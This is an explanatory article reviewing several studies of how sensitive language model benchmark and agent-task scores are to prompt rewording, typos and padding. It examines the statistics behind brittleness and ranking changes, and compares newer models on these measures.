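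A judge that was too lenient could also hide real differences, so Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. People and the judge largely agreed. For 73% of the questions, the model's answers were either all right or all wrong across the templates, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates matter little. But for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA, whether the answer was right depended on the template. Total accuracy can still stay almost constant, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, as with Model C.

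### Drops in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

Romanou and colleagues changed both the questions and the text around them. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. The table gives the drop in percentage points for the most damaging change in each group, with 95% intervals that reflect how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks.

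| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words (typing errors, deleted small words, extra spaces, split or merged words) | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) |
| Padding (quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends) | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) |
| Additions (a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase) | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) |
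| Paraphrase | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) |
| Average of the four groups | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Using only the worst change makes the drop larger. Averaged over all six changes to words, the drop was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. The program's default rate of typing errors is also far higher than most people's.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 with only minimal reasoning, an unfavorable setting that they say is common in evaluations because it saves computation. It scored 74.0% on the original questions, below the 75.7% of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Oddly, ten of the fifteen changes lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including one that only added spaces around punctuation. Perhaps almost any edit to a question lowers its accuracy, or perhaps its single run on the originals scored unusually high, and repeated runs could have shown which explanation was right.

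Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, the largest drop in the main results. This drop of 21.6 points is close to the "~21%" in the paper's summary. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding lowered the model's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so confusion about the questions doesn't easily explain a score of 10.7%. The scoring program accepts only an option letter inside a special marker, and the model may often have failed to write its answer there.

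Another analysis also suggests that failed answer extraction accounts for some of the measured loss in accuracy. Romanou and colleagues left out questions where their program couldn't extract an answer when they studied step-by-step reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5. On the remaining questions, typing errors, deleted small words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points when the model answered without that reasoning. The average for the same three changes is 5.1 points in the main results. Failed extraction may explain only part of the difference, since the two analyses probably also weight the benchmarks differently. A model that doesn't follow the answer format can still cause trouble for a user whose software expects it, but this is a different problem from misreading a question.

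### What the 99.8% and 63% mean

Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of altered questions kept their meaning, which they define as keeping the same gold answer. They tested this on the four riskiest types of word change, and the judge, GPT-5, found five damaged questions among 2,400. Three experts also labeled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them in 94% of cases.

The two percentages are hard to reconcile. If the judge accepts nearly every question but disagrees with the experts 6% of the time, the experts must be rejecting many questions that it accepts. Unless they saw a more difficult mix, they would have rejected about 6% of the questions. That is nearly as large as Claude Opus 4.5's worst drop, so damaged questions could account for a good part of that drop.

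A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. However, one swap between neighbors is enough to alter a ranking, and some of these models had similar scores on the original questions. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.4% and Llama 3.1 70B 64.7%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models at this level is about 2 points on a benchmark of 500 questions, so the two might have changed places on new questions of the same kind.

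The average correlation between the old and new rankings shows the size of the effect better. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typing errors, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Padding the text with quotation marks or line breaks therefore changed the rankings most, even though it changes none of the words.

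### Splitting the variance

Some questions are hard for a model in every version, while others are right in one version and wrong in the next. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation. If p_i is the share of versions of question i that the model gets right, and p̄ is the average over all questions, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within questions}}$$

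Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. In the example at the start of this section, the four questions have p_i values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so p̄ is 0.625 and the total is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only question 3 is answered correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. It contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four questions. The brittleness score is therefore 0.0625/0.234, or about 27%. The three wrong answers to question 4 add nothing, because the score depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

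Romanou and colleagues found that changes between versions accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. It would be easy to read this as meaning that half of a model's performance depends on wording. But the score is a ratio, and the total shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. The two invented models below answer 100 questions each:

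| | Always right | Right in half of the versions | Always wrong | Accuracy | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 96 | 4 | 0 | 98% | 51% |
| Model N | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% | 21% |

Model M has a much higher brittleness score than Model N, although it is unstable on only four questions and Model N is unstable on 20. A benchmark that has become easy for most models can look brittle for the same reason. Changes between versions accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to saturation, meaning that many models are now similarly good at the questions.

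The score also includes run-to-run noise, because each model answered each version only once. The example would still give 27% if the model got question 3 right half of the time without any alteration. Romanou and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound on the effect of their changes. Their appendix gives a formula with a third part for repeated runs, which would require several answers to every version.

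### Does robustness come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a model becomes consistent on a task once it has mastered it. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, from IMDB film reviews to GPQA. They ran each example under 24 conditions, combining two prompt templates, two options for the number of worked examples, three noise settings (none, altered spaces or random strings) and two temperatures.

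On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate, and between 81% and 94% of the reviews got the same answer in all 24 versions. If a model's success on each version had been independent of its success on the others, the figure would have been 33% to 54%. On datasets where accuracy was below about 80%, the figure expected under independence is practically zero, and the models exceeded that too. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in strict consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness will largely improve along with performance, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring it.

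The 92.4% reflects differences between datasets more than differences between models. Average accuracy ran from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and a spread this wide will dominate any such comparison. Models with nearly equal accuracy on the same dataset could still differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss had accuracies within a point of each other, but the larger one gave the same answer throughout on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on only 56%.

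Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also use published results on questions about tables. These support the general trend, with an exception on FinQA, a set of financial questions. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models on FinQA (4%) but the highest robustness score (0.63). The robustness score measures how much a model's performance varies between versions of each example, so a model that nearly always fails looks stable.

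The researchers report that no kind of change had more than a small effect on average accuracy, and suggest that the changes act like random noise. This is consistent with many individual answers changing while the gains and losses cancel out. Some of the noise is literally random, since at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6 a model can give different answers to identical prompts. The study left out closed models because of their cost. With 100 examples per dataset, each consistency score has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

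Rabanser and colleagues dispute the broader argument that capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. If an agent that succeeds 90% of the time always fails on the same tasks, its developer can find those tasks and avoid giving them to it, which isn't possible with an agent that has the same success rate but fails on different tasks each time.

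### Why the studies differ

The three studies changed different parts of the input and measured different things:

| | Hua and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions and answer format | Mostly the question, also padding and additions | Template, worked examples, noise, temperature |
| How they scored answers | Conventional methods, then a language model as judge | Option letter inside a required marker | Exact match with the gold answer |
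| Main measure | Spread of total accuracy, stability of rankings | Worst drop in each group, brittleness | Same answer in all 24 versions |
| Models | Four small open models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, six open models | Nine open models |
| Reasoning | No reasoning models | Allowed before the answer, minimal for GPT-5 | Final answer only |

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when we compare similar changes to the text. Hua and colleagues found that new instructions around an intact question hardly changed total accuracy. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing the question lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The larger drops they found for this model came from damaged spelling and spacing, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

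The claim about mastery also fits Hua and colleagues' human ratings. Gemma-2 was about 90% accurate on ARC-Challenge, and for 86% of the questions checked, its answers under the 12 templates were all right or all wrong. On the much harder GPQA, this was true of only 52% of the questions checked.

The disagreement is over the remaining instability. Rigid scoring can't explain why the model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions that people checked by hand. The smaller gpt-oss model was also inconsistent on BoolQ despite its high accuracy. But none of the three studies separated the effect of its changes from ordinary variation between runs, so the share of instability due to wording could be considerably smaller.

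### Newer models and more reasoning

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on general assistant tasks and airline customer service, with five paraphrases of each instruction. Some models were much more sensitive to paraphrase than others, and the latest ones were generally a little better. Most models coped well when tools failed or returned data in a new format, which makes their trouble with rewording more surprising. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised every agent's accuracy.

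Several smaller checks from 2026 found little sensitivity to rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with and without extended reasoning. In both modes, every model's moral judgments were 90% to 100% consistent under paraphrase, contrary to the study's prediction. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two subjects they would attend to first, such as a painting or a dog caught in the rain. It ran each of 262 reworded questions four times and found no statistically reliable shift. These questions have no gold label, so the results concern only consistency.

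*Magenta* (2026) reports that K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7% when problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition were paraphrased, which is a drop from 27 to 26 correct answers out of 30. A difference of one problem could easily change on a second run. The smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 24 to 21. When the models worked with Magenta, a system that checks their reasoning in Lean, both solved all 30 problems in the original and paraphrased wordings.

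More reasoning does not reliably make a model less sensitive. In Romanou and colleagues' analysis, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy overall but reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a recorded sequence of actions against an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to the instruction's wording, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's more sensitive. Larger models in the same family also tended to be more sensitive.

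*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these studies and goes beyond rewording. It removes information that agents need, adds irrelevant information, or makes some of the original information false. Agents could still complete the tasks, but sometimes only by asking for what was missing, so a lower score may mean that a task had become harder. On professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2.

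DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of the ten models on the unaltered professional tasks, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 when the tasks were altered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is rated almost the same on a general capability index, fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. There were just 25 tasks, so the original scores are imprecise, but such a large gap between two similar models is unlikely to be chance. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, from 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the unaltered version. It rarely questioned the altered information and often acted on it without checking.
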